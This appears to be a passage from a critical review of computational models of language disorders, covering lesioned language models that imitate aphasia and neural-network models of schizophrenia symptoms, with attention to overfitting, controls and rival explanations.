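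Ruml and Caramazza (2000), in *An Evaluation of a Computational Model of Lexical Access*, argued that even the original model departed substantially from some patients' profiles, and that its further predictions gave little support to its particular assumptions. Dell and colleagues replied in the same year that any deliberately simplified model will depart from the data somewhere, and that a model should be judged against its rivals and by whether it explains results beyond those it was fitted to. I would not count a few poor fits against a model with two adjustable numbers either, but by their standard the good fits don't count for much, since a rival had matched them. Later researchers compared the fitted connection strengths with where patients' brains were damaged, and such outside evidence can distinguish between rival accounts of the fault.

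*Lichtheim 2* (Ueno, Saito and colleagues, 2011) started from the anatomy instead. It updated Lichtheim's nineteenth-century diagram as a trained network with two pathways between hearing and speech, a dorsal one along the top of the language areas and a ventral one through the areas for meaning. The network learned to repeat, understand and produce words. Lesioning different layers then produced patterns resembling several classical types of aphasia. For instance, damage to the dorsal pathway mainly impaired repetition, as in conduction aphasia. Each layer stood for a brain region from the start, so the model predicts where an injury should be as well as which errors it should cause. However, the correspondence with anatomy is partly an assumption of the design, so lesioning the network could not have revealed it.

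### Are the lesions selective or only severe?

Nobody designed large language models to imitate the brain's language areas, so reproducing a type of aphasia by damaging one would be more surprising than doing so in Lichtheim 2. Most attempts have tried to reproduce two classical types. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in short, ungrammatical phrases, but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

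Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, damaged OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its 16 layers, a router chooses eight of 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, to process each token. Wang and colleagues replaced the weights of one expert at a time with random numbers and measured the effect on the model's ability to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning and on its preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones.

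Wang and colleagues found 551 experts whose loss lowered the meaning score and 1,020 whose loss lowered the grammar score. The model has only 1,024 experts, so at least 547 must be on both lists. Most of the individual effects were tiny, and the case for specialised experts depends on those at the top of each list. But four of the fifteen most important experts for meaning were also among the fifteen most important for grammar, and one of these four, in the first layer, ranked first on both lists. The researchers left these four out of the larger lesions to make the deficits more specific. That is reasonable for simulating Broca's aphasia, but the simulation can't show that the model separates grammar from meaning, because it excludes the clearest evidence against that separation.

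Damaging the top tenth of the grammar list reduced accuracy from 75.4 to 57.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Damaging the top tenth of the meaning list reduced the correlation with human judgements from 0.57 to 0.11. Each curve shows a lesion's effect on the same test that was used to select the lesion. A double dissociation would also require each lesion to spare the other ability.

The comparison with patients rests largely on sample answers. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with the grammar lesion repeated the word "classic" five times in a row. Wang and colleagues compare this with a patient with Broca's aphasia who kept returning to "the bread". The two answers look alike, but small language models often get stuck repeating themselves even without damage.

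Wang and colleagues froze the damaged experts and retrained the rest on everyday dialogues, which brought the grammar score back up to 65.4 per cent and raised the meaning score from 0.09 to 0.21. Training on examples from the tests themselves raised both scores above their original levels, with grammar reaching 98.9 per cent, but this resembles coaching for an exam more than recovery from a stroke.

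In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OLMoE and OLMo, a related model without experts, on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They ranked each model's components by how much they contributed to this training, using the size of each weight multiplied by the size of its gradient. Then they damaged the top 0.5 to 2 per cent in the original model and compared the results with random damage to the same number of components, a control missing from the first study.

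Targeted damage lowered the score on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, much more than random damage did, so the selected components matter more than average. But a component with large weights and large gradients may be important for producing any text, so this result doesn't show that the selected components matter especially for the abilities lost in Broca's aphasia. A stricter control would select components the same way using the speech of healthy people, or increase the random damage until the total score fell equally far.

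The main outcome was also a single number, the Aphasia Quotient, which combines scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. It measures how severe an aphasia is, whereas Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia differ in which abilities are worse. In OLMo, the scores for the two lesions converged as the damage increased. In OLMoE, the Wernicke-linked lesion lowered the score faster than the Broca-linked one, but a patient can have a lower score without having a different type of aphasia. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the type of aphasia from text. It assigned 80 to 95 per cent of the outputs to the intended type, but those outputs came from the models trained to talk like patients, not from the lesioned ones. For the lesioned models, the evidence of type is a set of example replies, such as OLMoE with the Broca-linked lesion answering "Yes" to "How are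 you today?"

Automatic similarity scores can also be misleading. Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, compared a Chinese model's descriptions of a picture with those of 51 patients, using scores based on shared words and similar meanings. They damaged the most influential 1 per cent of the weights in each of the model's 224 weight matrices. The output was closest to Broca's aphasia for 16 matrices, to Wernicke's for five and to global aphasia, a severe loss of nearly all language, for three.

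In the global cases, the damaged model printed strings of random symbols, apparently because it could no longer produce Chinese characters properly, a problem no patient has. Wang and Li also take the figure of 16 as a sign that Broca's aphasia is the hardest type to reproduce, reasoning that more parts of the model had to be damaged. But if each lesion was separate, as their procedure suggests, finding 16 ways to produce Broca-like output would more naturally suggest that this type is easy to reproduce.

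### A lesion for every patient

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, took up Dell's task and tried to match individual patients. They gave the pictures from the Philadelphia Naming Test to LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The undamaged model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly. They used only those 158 and scaled the results up to 175.

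To make a lesion, they chose one of the model's 40 layers and a random share of its units, from 10 to 100 per cent. They then multiplied each weight w belonging to those units by a random factor:

w′ = w(1 + ε), where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

With ten values of σ, this gives 4,000 settings. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which determined the units to damage, for a total of 200,000 lesioned models. For each of 278 stroke survivors, they looked for the setting and seed that best matched the patient's profile.

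A category counted as matched if the model's number of responses was within a tolerance of the patient's, based on how much people's scores vary when they take the test twice. The best lesion matched at least six of the seven categories (five types of error, correct answers and no response) for 97.8 per cent of patients, and all seven for 79.5 per cent.

These figures depend a great deal on the rule for choosing the lesion. The table gives the share of patients matched on at least six categories under each rule.

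| How the lesion was chosen | Patients matched |
|---|---|
| Best setting and best of 50 seeds | 97.8% |
| Same setting, median result over the 50 seeds | 55.8% |
| Best of five settings drawn at random | 34.9% |
| One setting drawn at random | 13.4% |

If only one lesion in a thousand would match a given patient, the chance that at least one of 4,000 independently drawn lesions matched would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The actual lesions are not independent, so this is only a guide, but it shows how a large search can find a match for nearly everyone. Yang and colleagues write that they used no parameter fitting for individual patients. I don't see how choosing the best of 200,000 lesions for each patient differs from fitting, except that Dell and colleagues had fewer numbers to adjust.

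The tolerances are also wide. Patients produced 14 neologisms on average, and the margin is about 23 either way, so a model that produced anywhere from none to about 37 would match the average patient in this category.

Yang and colleagues argue that the matches are not accidental because real lesions did better than artificial profiles with similar statistics. Given five tries per patient, the real lesions matched 34.9 per cent of patients on six categories and the artificial profiles matched 25.8 per cent. On five categories there was practically no difference. It is also hard to tell what this comparison isolates, because the artificial profiles have no correlations between categories according to the main text but preserve those correlations according to the supplement. To judge the figure of 97.8 per cent, we would need to know how often a search through 200,000 artificial profiles succeeds,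 which a comparison with five tries can't show.

The 55.8 per cent figure is more informative because it means that, for about half the patients, the match usually held when different units were damaged. The layer and severity of a lesion therefore do carry some information about the errors it causes. But Yang and colleagues had still chosen that layer and severity by looking at the patient's answers.

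Very different lesions could also match the same patient. Yang and colleagues looked at six patients in detail and compared each one's best lesion with the setting that did best across seeds. For one patient, the best lesion damaged 30 per cent of units in layer 34 with σ at 1.6, while the best setting across seeds damaged 10 per cent of units in layer 10 with σ at 1.1. For all six patients, both lesions matched at least six categories. Confining the damage to the units most active during naming also made little difference. On 20 of the seeds, such lesions matched 58.3 per cent of patients, compared with 59.4 per cent for the ordinary ones. A patient's profile therefore does little to identify which part of the model to damage, and there is little reason to expect the resulting lesion to reveal much about the patient's brain. Yang and colleagues agree that similar outputs do not imply similar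 mechanisms, although they hope such models could become "digital twins" of patients for planning therapy.

I learn more from the type of error that their search rarely produced. Averaged over seeds, formal errors, which are real words that sound like the target, made up at most about 8 per cent of responses even in the most susceptible layer. The average was 38 per cent in patients who mainly make formal errors, and four of the six patients whom no lesion matched were of this kind. Yang and colleagues explain that the damaged model easily produces nonwords that sound like the target but doesn't look up real words by their sound. In Dell's model, feedback from sounds to words makes this lookup possible. The shortage of formal errors, which persisted throughout the search, thus points to a specific difference between LLaVA and at least one good theory of human naming.

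Even the formal errors that did occur may not all be equivalent to a patient's. One published example is the answer "Pair" to a picture of a pear, which would be correct if a patient said it aloud.

### From errors to a place in the brain

A more ambitious proposal is to use patients' brain scans to interpret lesions in a model. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues used the same database as Yang and colleagues, which covers 410 people with aphasia after a stroke. Only 214 had suitable data for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted a linear equation that uses the proportions of a patient's errors to predict how badly the region is damaged. In tests on patients left out of the fitting, the equations explained at most 26 per cent of the variation in damage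 to a region.

They then lesioned LLaVA in many different ways and used the equations to predict a brain lesion from the errors of each damaged version. To check each prediction, they averaged the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The prediction correlated better with this average than with the average of five random patients for 67.1 per cent of the model lesions in naming and 68.3 per cent in sentence completion. Chance would give about 50 per cent. The mean gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

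But this check would probably succeed for errors from any source. Suppose someone invents a profile with 40 per cent semantic errors and no neologisms. The equations, which were fitted to all the patients, would predict the lesion typical of people who make such errors. The five patients with the most similar errors come from that same group, so their lesions should resemble the prediction even though no language model was involved. Fridriksson and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee agreement, and a third of the lesions did fail the check. Still, success mainly shows that the equations work for patients and that the model's errors fall within the range of the patients' errors.

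Their finding about the brain's two language pathways has the same weakness. The predicted brain damage lay further towards the ventral pathway when lesions to the model caused mostly semantic errors, and further towards the dorsal pathway when they caused mostly sound errors. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may come from the patients used to fit the equations. Two of them also own stakes in companies that hold patents on the technique.

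They suggest starting instead from patients' errors and looking for the model lesions that produce similar ones. If the lesions that matched semantic problems were consistently in one set of layers and those that matched sound problems in another, that would be evidence about how the model is organised. Yang and colleagues have since done roughly this kind of search, and the lesions they found for a single patient could be more than 20 layers apart.

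### Do the symptoms go together as they do in patients?

All these studies looked for resemblances, and most selected lesions or components with the help of patients' data. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, instead damaged every part of several models in the same way and counted the symptoms that appeared. They used five models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In every layer they lesioned each of seven weight matrices, four belonging to attention and three to the feed-forward layer, by setting 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights to zero. (Replacing the weights with their overall mean gave similar results in a smaller check.)

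Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 112,426 answers that the lesioned models gave to prompts such as "Tell me about your first job". It checked each answer for 21 possible symptoms, including vague meaning, missing function words and false starts. It also checked 6,000 samples of speech from people with aphasia and healthy speakers for the same symptoms, except two related to pauses.

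Damage to feed-forward layers led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while damage to attention did relatively more harm to fluency and the forms of words. The difference was consistent but small, about as large as the effect of increasing a lesion's severity by one step. Given the symptoms of one type of lesion in a model it was not trained on, a classifier correctly identified whether the lesion was in attention or a feed-forward layer only 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Scores from a second model, Gemma 4, also showed a difference between the two kinds of lesion in a smaller sample, but the symptoms that made up the difference were not the same as in Gemini's scores. There is therefore decent evidence that the lesions have different effects, but much weaker evidence about what the differences are.

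The symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Problems with meaning and grammar were most common after lesions in the first half of a model, while problems with fluency and word forms peaked about 60 per cent of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70 per cent had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues found this order surprising, since meaning seems more advanced than word forms. They speculate that the later layers deal with the details of putting a message into words.

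In the two studies of LLaVA, errors also depended on which layers were damaged, but the layers most associated with semantic errors differed. These errors peaked after damage to roughly layers 8 to 20 in Fridriksson and colleagues' study, and to layers 17 to 29 in Yang and colleagues' study. Both studies used the same model and naming test but different ranges of damage, so a claim that certain layers handle meaning needs to specify how severe the lesion was.

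The lesioned models' symptoms differed greatly from the patients'. Gemini labelled the meaning as unclear in 45.2 per cent of the human samples and 14.4 per cent of the models' answers. It marked word-finding difficulty, the most typical symptom of aphasia, in 22.2 per cent of human samples and 0.3 per cent of the models' answers. The models got stuck in repetitive loops far more often, in 43.4 per cent of answers compared with 10.9 per cent of human samples.

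Repetition in the lesioned models is not good evidence that they have a peculiar aphasia of their own, because the undamaged models did nearly the same. On prompts that asked for connected text, the category containing loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers had an average symptom rate of 33.4 per cent in lesioned models and 32.3 per cent in intact ones. Semantic symptoms averaged 4.3 per cent with lesions and 4.4 per cent without. The models repeated themselves partly because they always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues sampled tokens at random and penalised repetition in one of the models, the loops caused by one type of feed-forward lesion disappeared.

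This weakens the comparison in two ways. The damage didn't cause most of the excess repetition, so that repetition isn't evidence of what the damaged parts do. And if the average lesion barely changed how often symptoms appeared, the study compared people with aphasia to many models that were hardly impaired. The models' low rate of word-finding difficulty may partly reflect lesions that were too mild. How severe a lesion must be to cause symptoms also depends on the model's size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

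A clinical syndrome is a combination of symptoms, so a better test is whether the models' symptoms occur together in the same combinations as in patients. Speech-language pathologists marked the symptoms in 306 human texts and 255 texts from language models. Fifty of the human texts met the rules for a classical syndrome such as Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and none of the model texts did. Among the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms had a correlation above 0.2, compared with three pairs among the model texts. But five out of six human texts did not meet the rules for any syndrome either, so the classical types are a demanding standard for short samples. In the larger set scored by Gemini, the pattern of correlations in the models somewhat resembled the human one (r = 0.37), but the resemblance disappeared when the models sampled their tokens.

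Roll and colleagues also show how easy it is to find a match by looking for one. They compared the average profile of each of the seven types of lesion with that of each group of speakers and picked out the most similar pairs. Lesions to one of the feed-forward matrices looked most like Broca's aphasia, with a similarity of 0.67 (1 is a perfect match), and lesions to another looked most like Wernicke's, at 0.59. A study that reported only these two pairs would seem to have found the model's versions of both syndromes. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the pairing of anomic aphasia (mainly a difficulty in finding words) with lesions to the attention key matrix remained statistically significant, with a similarity of 0.81. But the profile of healthy speakers was also most similar to that of the key lesions, at 0.70.

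In another small test, they asked whether lesions raise the probability that a model assigns to patients' speech. They used a Gemma model to calculate the probabilities of 50 samples from patients and 50 from healthy speakers. The intact model assigned lower probabilities to the patients' speech. Two different lesions left the gap between the groups almost unchanged, so the damaged model was no closer to predicting the kind of language that patients produce.

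### What held-out symptoms and patients would add

A match between model and patient is stronger evidence when the model could easily have failed to produce it. If researchers choose a lesion because it reproduces a patient's errors, they need to test the model against data they didn't use to choose the lesion.

The simplest option is for Yang and colleagues to select a lesion using half of the pictures in the naming test and check whether it still matches the patient on the other half. This would show how many matches arose by chance in the search. It would show little about how the model is organised, because both halves test the same ability and a lesion of the right general severity might match the patient on both.

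A model is less likely to pass a test by luck if it has to predict a different symptom from the one it was fitted to. Dell and colleagues ran this kind of test when they fitted their model to naming and predicted repetition. The prediction depended on the structural claim that the two tasks share the step from words to sounds. A similar test is possible with LLaVA, since Fridriksson and colleagues have already tested lesioned versions of it on picture naming and sentence completion, and their database has patients' results for both. One could choose a lesion using a patient's naming errors alone, then use the lesioned model to predict the patient's errors in sentence completion. A good result would suggest that the two tasks depend on each other in the model somewhat as they do in people. To be convincing, the prediction would have to be more accurate than one based only on the overall severity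 of the patient's aphasia, because people with severe aphasia tend to do badly on both tasks.

Yang and colleagues search for a new lesion to match each patient, so their results can't be used to predict the next patient's errors. To test whether brain injuries correspond to model lesions in any general way, they could use half of the patients to work out a rule, for example that damage to a certain brain region corresponds to noise in certain layers. They could then apply the rule to the other patients' brain scans and predict their naming errors before looking at them. If the rule worked, the layer of a lesion would correspond to something in the brain. I doubt that such a simple rule exists for LLaVA, because very different lesions can match the same patient, but nobody seems to have tried to find one.

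Even then, a second model with a different structure might predict the new data equally well, just as Foygel and Dell's model fitted the original 21 patients. So the most useful data to hold back are those for which the rival models' predictions differ.

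## When several faults produce the same symptoms of schizophrenia, how can one choose between them?

Schizophrenia is a mental illness in which people may hear voices, hold delusions, or repeatedly lose track of what they are saying, a symptom psychiatrists call thought disorder. Many patients also withdraw from other people and have trouble with attention and memory. A stroke leaves damage that a scan or an autopsy can reveal, but nobody has found a single visible lesion that causes schizophrenia. Uli Grasemann notes in the doctoral thesis *A computational model of language pathology in schizophrenia* that it has no reliable laboratory test either. Clinicians recognise key symptoms from what patients say.

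Modellers of schizophrenia have no injury to copy. They guess a fault, build it into a network that performs normally, and check whether the network then makes the same mistakes as patients. If it does, the fault is enough to produce those mistakes. But patients might have a different fault with the same effects, as the rival lesions in the picture-naming models showed. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well.

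### Turning down the gain

Cohen and Servan-Schreiber (1992), in *Context, Cortex, and Dopamine*, proposed that one fault, trouble keeping context in mind, explains patients' difficulties with three quite different tasks. They used "context" to mean information, such as the instructions for a task, that determines how to respond to something without being part of the response. They argued that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, maintains context and needs the chemical messenger dopamine to do so.

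To simulate a shortage of dopamine, they changed how strongly units respond to their input:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−g·net + b))

Here net is the sum of the unit's weighted inputs, g is the gain, and b is a constant that keeps the unit's activity fairly low when it has no input. If b is 1, the activity with no input is 0.27 at any gain. With a net input of 2, the activity is 0.73 at the normal gain of 1 but only 0.55 at a gain of 0.6. With a net input of −2, it is 0.05 at the normal gain and 0.10 at the lower one. Lower gain shrinks the difference between a strongly excited unit and a strongly inhibited one from 0.68 to 0.45, so random noise can more easily blur the pattern the units hold.

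The first task was the Stroop task, in which people either read a colour word or name the colour of its ink. Naming the ink is hard when the word conflicts with it, as when RED is printed in green. The table shows response times averaged across the three patient studies that Cohen and Servan-Schreiber used.

| | Healthy people | Patients | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading words | 0.42 s | 0.53 s | 26% |
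| Naming colours | 0.60 s | 0.80 s | 32% |
| Naming colours of conflicting words | 1.04 s | 1.47 s | 41% |

Patients were slower than healthy people at everything, and the gap was largest in the conflict condition. This could mean that they have a specific problem with attention, or that a general slowness shows up most on the hardest task.

The network for the Stroop task has one pathway for words and another for colours. It gets more training on words, so the word pathway is stronger. A few "task demand" units hold the instruction and make the relevant pathway more responsive, which lets the network name the ink colour despite the stronger word pathway. When Cohen and Servan-Schreiber lowered the gain of these units to 0.6, responses slowed in every condition, but disproportionately when word and ink conflicted. They also tested the rival explanation of general slowing by slowing the whole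 network until it matched the patients' speed at reading words. This slowed all responses but didn't reproduce the extra slowing in the conflict condition. Raising the amount of activity needed for a response failed in a similar way.

The second task was a version of the continuous performance test, in which people watch a series of letters and respond whenever a letter repeats the one before it, so the previous letter is the context. Healthy people miss 17 per cent of the repeats and give false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The trained network made no mistakes, so Cohen and Servan-Schreiber added random noise until its error rates were similar to theirs. They then lowered the gain to 0.6 in the units that store the previous letter. Misses rose to 44.9 per cent and false alarms to 8.9 per cent, close to the patients' results.

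In the third task, people interpret ambiguous words. Patients who hear that a farmer needs a new pen for his cattle are more likely than other people to think of a writing pen. In an experiment that Cohen had helped to run, patients made more of these errors than the comparison group only when the clue came before the ambiguous word and had to be remembered. The network for this task learned 30 words, and a "discourse" module kept track of the topic. After CHICKEN, for example, a pattern for farming stayed active and led the network to interpret PEN as an enclosure. With the gain of the discourse units set to 0.6, the network made more of these errors, again only when the clue came first. The weakened pattern still worked if it was used immediately, but noise degraded it over time.

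This match is better evidence than most of those between damaged language models and people with aphasia. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber set all the other parameters to fit healthy people and then kept those values fixed. They chose 0.6 because it gave the best overall fit to the patients, but the same value had to fit all three tasks.

Cohen and Servan-Schreiber also acknowledged that other faults in the same module might give similar results, such as fewer units, faster decay of activity, or more noise. They preferred gain for biological reasons, but the evidence was uncertain. Most of the evidence that dopamine strengthens cells' responses came from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters had mostly found that dopamine inhibits cells, though perhaps because they used high doses. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber predicted, based on the success of their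 networks, that lower doses would strengthen responses there too. Until someone confirmed this, the biological evidence was only weak support for choosing gain over the other faults.

Later work still described a problem with context but attributed it to different faults. *Cognition and control in schizophrenia*, from Cohen's line of research, attributes the problem to noise in the dopamine system, which disrupts the "gating" of information into the prefrontal cortex. In 2021, Calvin and Redish found that upsetting the balance of excitation and inhibition throughout a network can disturb one part of it and cause similar problems with context, so a deficit in one part doesn't even show that the fault is confined to that part.

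### Voices from too many connections or too few

The psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman looked for the fault in brain development. The brain removes many of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, during childhood and adolescence, and this pruning lasts especially long in the prefrontal cortex. Hoffman and Dobscha (1989), in *Cortical Pruning and the Development of Schizophrenia*, pointed out that patients' frontal regions tend to use less energy than other people's, as they would if pruning had gone too far.

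*Synaptic elimination, neurodevelopment, and the mechanism of hallucinated "voices" in schizophrenia* (Hoffman and McGlashan, 1997) tested this idea on a small network that recognises spoken words. Part of the network serves as a working memory, so earlier words can help identify an unclear one. Hoffman and McGlashan removed connections within the working memory by a "Darwinian" rule, weakest first.

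Removing up to 65 per cent of these connections made the network better at recognising words, presumably because the weakest ones contributed more noise than information. When more were removed, its performance declined and it began to produce words without any input, which Hoffman and McGlashan compared to hearing voices. A later reconstruction of the network gave similar results. Correct recognition rose from 68 per cent to a peak of 91 per cent when 60 per cent of the connections were gone, and words without input became more frequent as the share of connections removed increased from 80 to 95 per cent.

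Hoffman and McGlashan also removed whole units to simulate the death of nerve cells. A small loss again improved performance, but a large loss, unlike extensive pruning, did not make the network produce words without input. This difference favours pruning over cell death as the explanation for the symptom. Anatomical evidence also favours pruning. McGlashan and Hoffman's *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Developmentally Reduced Synaptic Connectivity* cites autopsies and brain scans suggesting that patients have lost synapses and dendrites, the branches on which cells receive signals, rather than the cells themselves.

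*Mechanisms of Hallucinations*, a letter about the 1997 model, instead suggested faults in the circuits between the cortex and the thalamus, and in the signals the brain uses to mark its activity as its own. Irwin Feinberg criticised the model as too simple, and *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply* acknowledged that it had only 148 units. Another simple network produced much the same symptom after almost the opposite change, which matters more than the model's size.

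Eytan Ruppin, James Reggia and David Horn published that network in 1996. It stored memories as attractors, as the reading networks stored meanings, and normally needed a cue to recall one. They weakened the outside input and strengthened the network's internal connections to compensate. When they strengthened the connections enough, the network began to recall memories without a cue. In this account, patients hear voices because the surviving connections have become too strong, whereas in Hoffman and McGlashan's account too few connections survive.

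The 1996 model also conflicts with, or at least stretches, the assumption of subtractivity from single-patient neuropsychology, which treats a damaged system as a normal one with something missing. In the model, the symptom comes from the network's adjustment to the injury, so a researcher who relied on that assumption would look for the cause in the wrong place.

### Eight faults and the same patients

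So far, each group of modellers had shown that its own fault could produce some symptoms. A fairer test is to put several faults into one network and compare them with the same people. Hoffman, Grasemann and colleagues (2011), in *Using computational patients to evaluate illness mechanisms in schizophrenia*, did this with DISCERN, a neural network system that learns stories and retells them from memory. According to Discover magazine, it learned 28 stories. Some were autobiographical and others were impersonal crime stories, and each carried a code for its emotional tone.

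Hoffman and colleagues simulated eight faults, drawn from theories about working memory, the meanings of words, dopamine and prediction error. Prediction error, the difference between what a system predicted and what happened, drives learning. One fault, which they called hyperlearning, exaggerated this error signal while DISCERN was storing its memories. According to UT Austin's account of the work, after DISCERN had learned to recall its stories almost perfectly, Grasemann and Risto Miikkulainen trained it again with a higher learning rate to imitate an excess of dopamine. The learning rate is the size of each step in training. When it is too high, each story changes the shared weights too much and corrupts what they have stored about the others.

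Thirty-seven patients with schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder and 20 healthy people recalled a story after a delay. The two groups were similar in age, gender and parental education. Hoffman and colleagues measured how closely each faulty version of DISCERN reproduced the ways people's recall failed. All eight faults matched the healthy people equally well, but hyperlearning matched the patients significantly better than the other seven faults did.

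The networks with hyperlearning also systematically confused people from the autobiographical stories with people from the crime stories. Hoffman and colleagues compare this to fixed delusions in which patients believe that unrelated events are about them. They had not used these confusions to choose hyperlearning over the other faults, so the confusions are stronger evidence. But they looked for the confusions in the simulations that best matched the patients, so it is unclear whether the other faults would have caused them too.

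The result is somewhat more credible because the researchers expected a different one, so they are unlikely to have adjusted the system to favour it. The grant abstract on Grantome predicted that a loss of connections would cause derailed stories, shortened stories and fixed, delusion-like ones. Miikkulainen told The Chronicle of Higher Education (*Researchers at U. of Texas and Yale Use Computers to Simulate Schizophrenia*) that the team had expected excessive pruning to fit best.

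Hyperlearning was also at least the third fault that Hoffman had proposed. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber recount that in 1987 he overloaded a network with memories, after which it often settled into memories that didn't fit the input, or into states that matched no memory. Overload, pruning and hyperlearning can each produce something like a symptom of schizophrenia, and hyperlearning's success against seven rivals doesn't rule out a fault that nobody tested. IEEE Spectrum's *Schizophrenic computer points to new theory of disease* reports that Hoffman and Grasemann were using DISCERN to generate ideas, and that both accepted that proof could come only from the laboratory or the clinic.

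### Could the fitting procedure have found the right fault?

Sometimes behaviour can't distinguish two faults even in principle. Lowering the gain of a unit to 0.6 multiplies the sum of its inputs by 0.6:

g · Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ = Σⱼ (g·wⱼ)aⱼ

The right-hand side describes a unit with normal gain whose incoming connections are all 40 per cent weaker. Unless the modeller also adds noise to the sum, the two units behave identically on every task. In a patient, though, a dopamine shortage and weakened synapses would be different problems, perhaps with different treatments.

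Most rival faults differ at least a little in their effects, but the available data may not be good enough to detect the difference. Modellers check this with parameter recovery. They simulate data from a network whose fault they know, fit every rival fault to those data, and see whether the procedure picks the right one. For DISCERN, one could cut connections to create 37 artificial patients, record their recall, and fit all eight faults to it. Suppose one repeated this a hundred times. If hyperlearning fitted best in forty of the repetitions, finding that it also fitted the real patients best would be weak evidence for it, but the evidence would be much stronger if it had fitted best in only two.

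The healthy people's data suggest that this check would be worthwhile. If eight faults can reproduce ordinary forgetting equally well, the pattern of that forgetting reveals little about its cause. The patients' recall was evidently more informative, but how much more depends on how often the wrong fault would have fit best.

In *Theory-Driven Analysis of Natural Language Processing Measures of Thought Disorder*, Fradkin, Nour and Dolan (2023) did something close to parameter recovery with a language model. They point out that DISCERN's stories were very limited, with a vocabulary of 159 words, so they used GPT-2 to produce freer text. They introduced two known faults and tested which measurements of the text could distinguish them.

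The first fault made the choice of words more random. GPT-2 gives every possible next token a score z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T determines how strongly the scores affect the choice of words. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 per cent when T is 1 and only 60 per cent when T is 5. Dividing the scores by T is the same as multiplying them by a gain of 1/T, so this fault is similar to the one Cohen and Servan-Schreiber simulated, but applied to the final choice of words instead of the context. The second fault limited how much of the preceding text GPT-2 could use. A memory span of 200 tokens covered practically the whole text, while a span of 3 covered only the last three tokens.

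Fradkin and colleagues generated 2,400 passages of 200 tokens each, starting from six opening phrases such as "Most people start the day by". They varied the temperature from 1 to 5 in half of the passages and the memory span from 3 to 200 in the other half. One passage generated with a short memory span starts with getting up and going to the bathroom, then moves on to not wanting to be alone and giving something a shot.

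Two of the three researchers, clinicians with experience of psychosis, rated 249 passages without knowing which fault had produced them. Both faults, a short memory and a high temperature, made adjacent phrases seem less connected and made the text stray from its topic. Straying correlated more strongly with a short memory (0.68) than with a high temperature (0.37).

The automatic measures use the cosine to compare the meanings of words or sentences, much as Hinton and Shallice did. Some separated the faults better than others.

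| Measure | More random word choice | Shorter memory |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences | Rises | Rises |
| Distance in meaning between neighbouring words | Rises | Falls |
| Drift away from the opening phrase | No distinctive effect | Rises |

A researcher who measured only the distance between sentences could therefore tell that something was wrong, but not which fault caused it. Measuring the distance between neighbouring words as well would help, because one fault increases it and the other decreases it.

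Results from real patients are mixed. Fradkin and colleagues review some studies in which the meanings in patients' speech were further apart than in other people's, and others in which they were closer together. The studies used different measures, which may explain some of the conflict. Patients might also have both faults, or different patients might have different ones. Experiments on GPT-2 can show what each fault would look like on its own, but not which of these possibilities is true.

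Both changes leave GPT-2's weights the same and alter only the text it receives or how the program chooses from its output, so neither damages the model as a lesion would. About a fifth of the rated passages also resembled writing from the web more than disorganised speech, although this did not significantly affect the correlations with the clinicians' ratings.

### New tasks and outside evidence

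A fault that fits one task should also predict performance on others. For the continuous performance test, Cohen and Servan-Schreiber predicted that patients would do nearly as well as healthy people when letters follow one another within a second. If the gap is five seconds, healthy people should improve because they have more time, while patients should get worse because they have to hold the context longer.

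This would be a good test of the idea that patients lose context, but it wouldn't identify the fault, because faster decay in the context units or more noise would also do more harm over a longer gap. Another prediction, which concerns dopamine more directly, is that a drug that imitates dopamine should raise activity in the prefrontal cortex during tasks that depend on context and have little effect at other times. Researchers had already found that one such drug did not raise prefrontal activity in healthy people at rest, but nobody had yet given it during a suitable task.

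*A computational model of the episodic memory impairment in schizophrenia* (Tornatore, Imamoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared possible faults on a different task, remembering lists of words, using data from 179 patients and 184 healthy people. The patients recalled fewer words and in a less organised order. In the model, each recalled word brings back some of the context in which the person heard it, and this context helps to retrieve further words. The researchers let one parameter at a time differ between the groups. Two parameters accounted for most of the difference, one controlling how accurately people retrieve context and the other controlling when they stop trying to recall more words.

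The role of context fits Cohen and Servan-Schreiber's general idea quite well, even though this model defines context differently and doesn't include dopamine. The other parameter is harder to interpret, because people may stop early for reasons that have little to do with memory, such as fatigue. Tornatore and colleagues used the model to predict whether each person was a patient, after fitting it without that person's data. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for always guessing "healthy". The model describes an average difference between the groups much better than it describes any particular patient.

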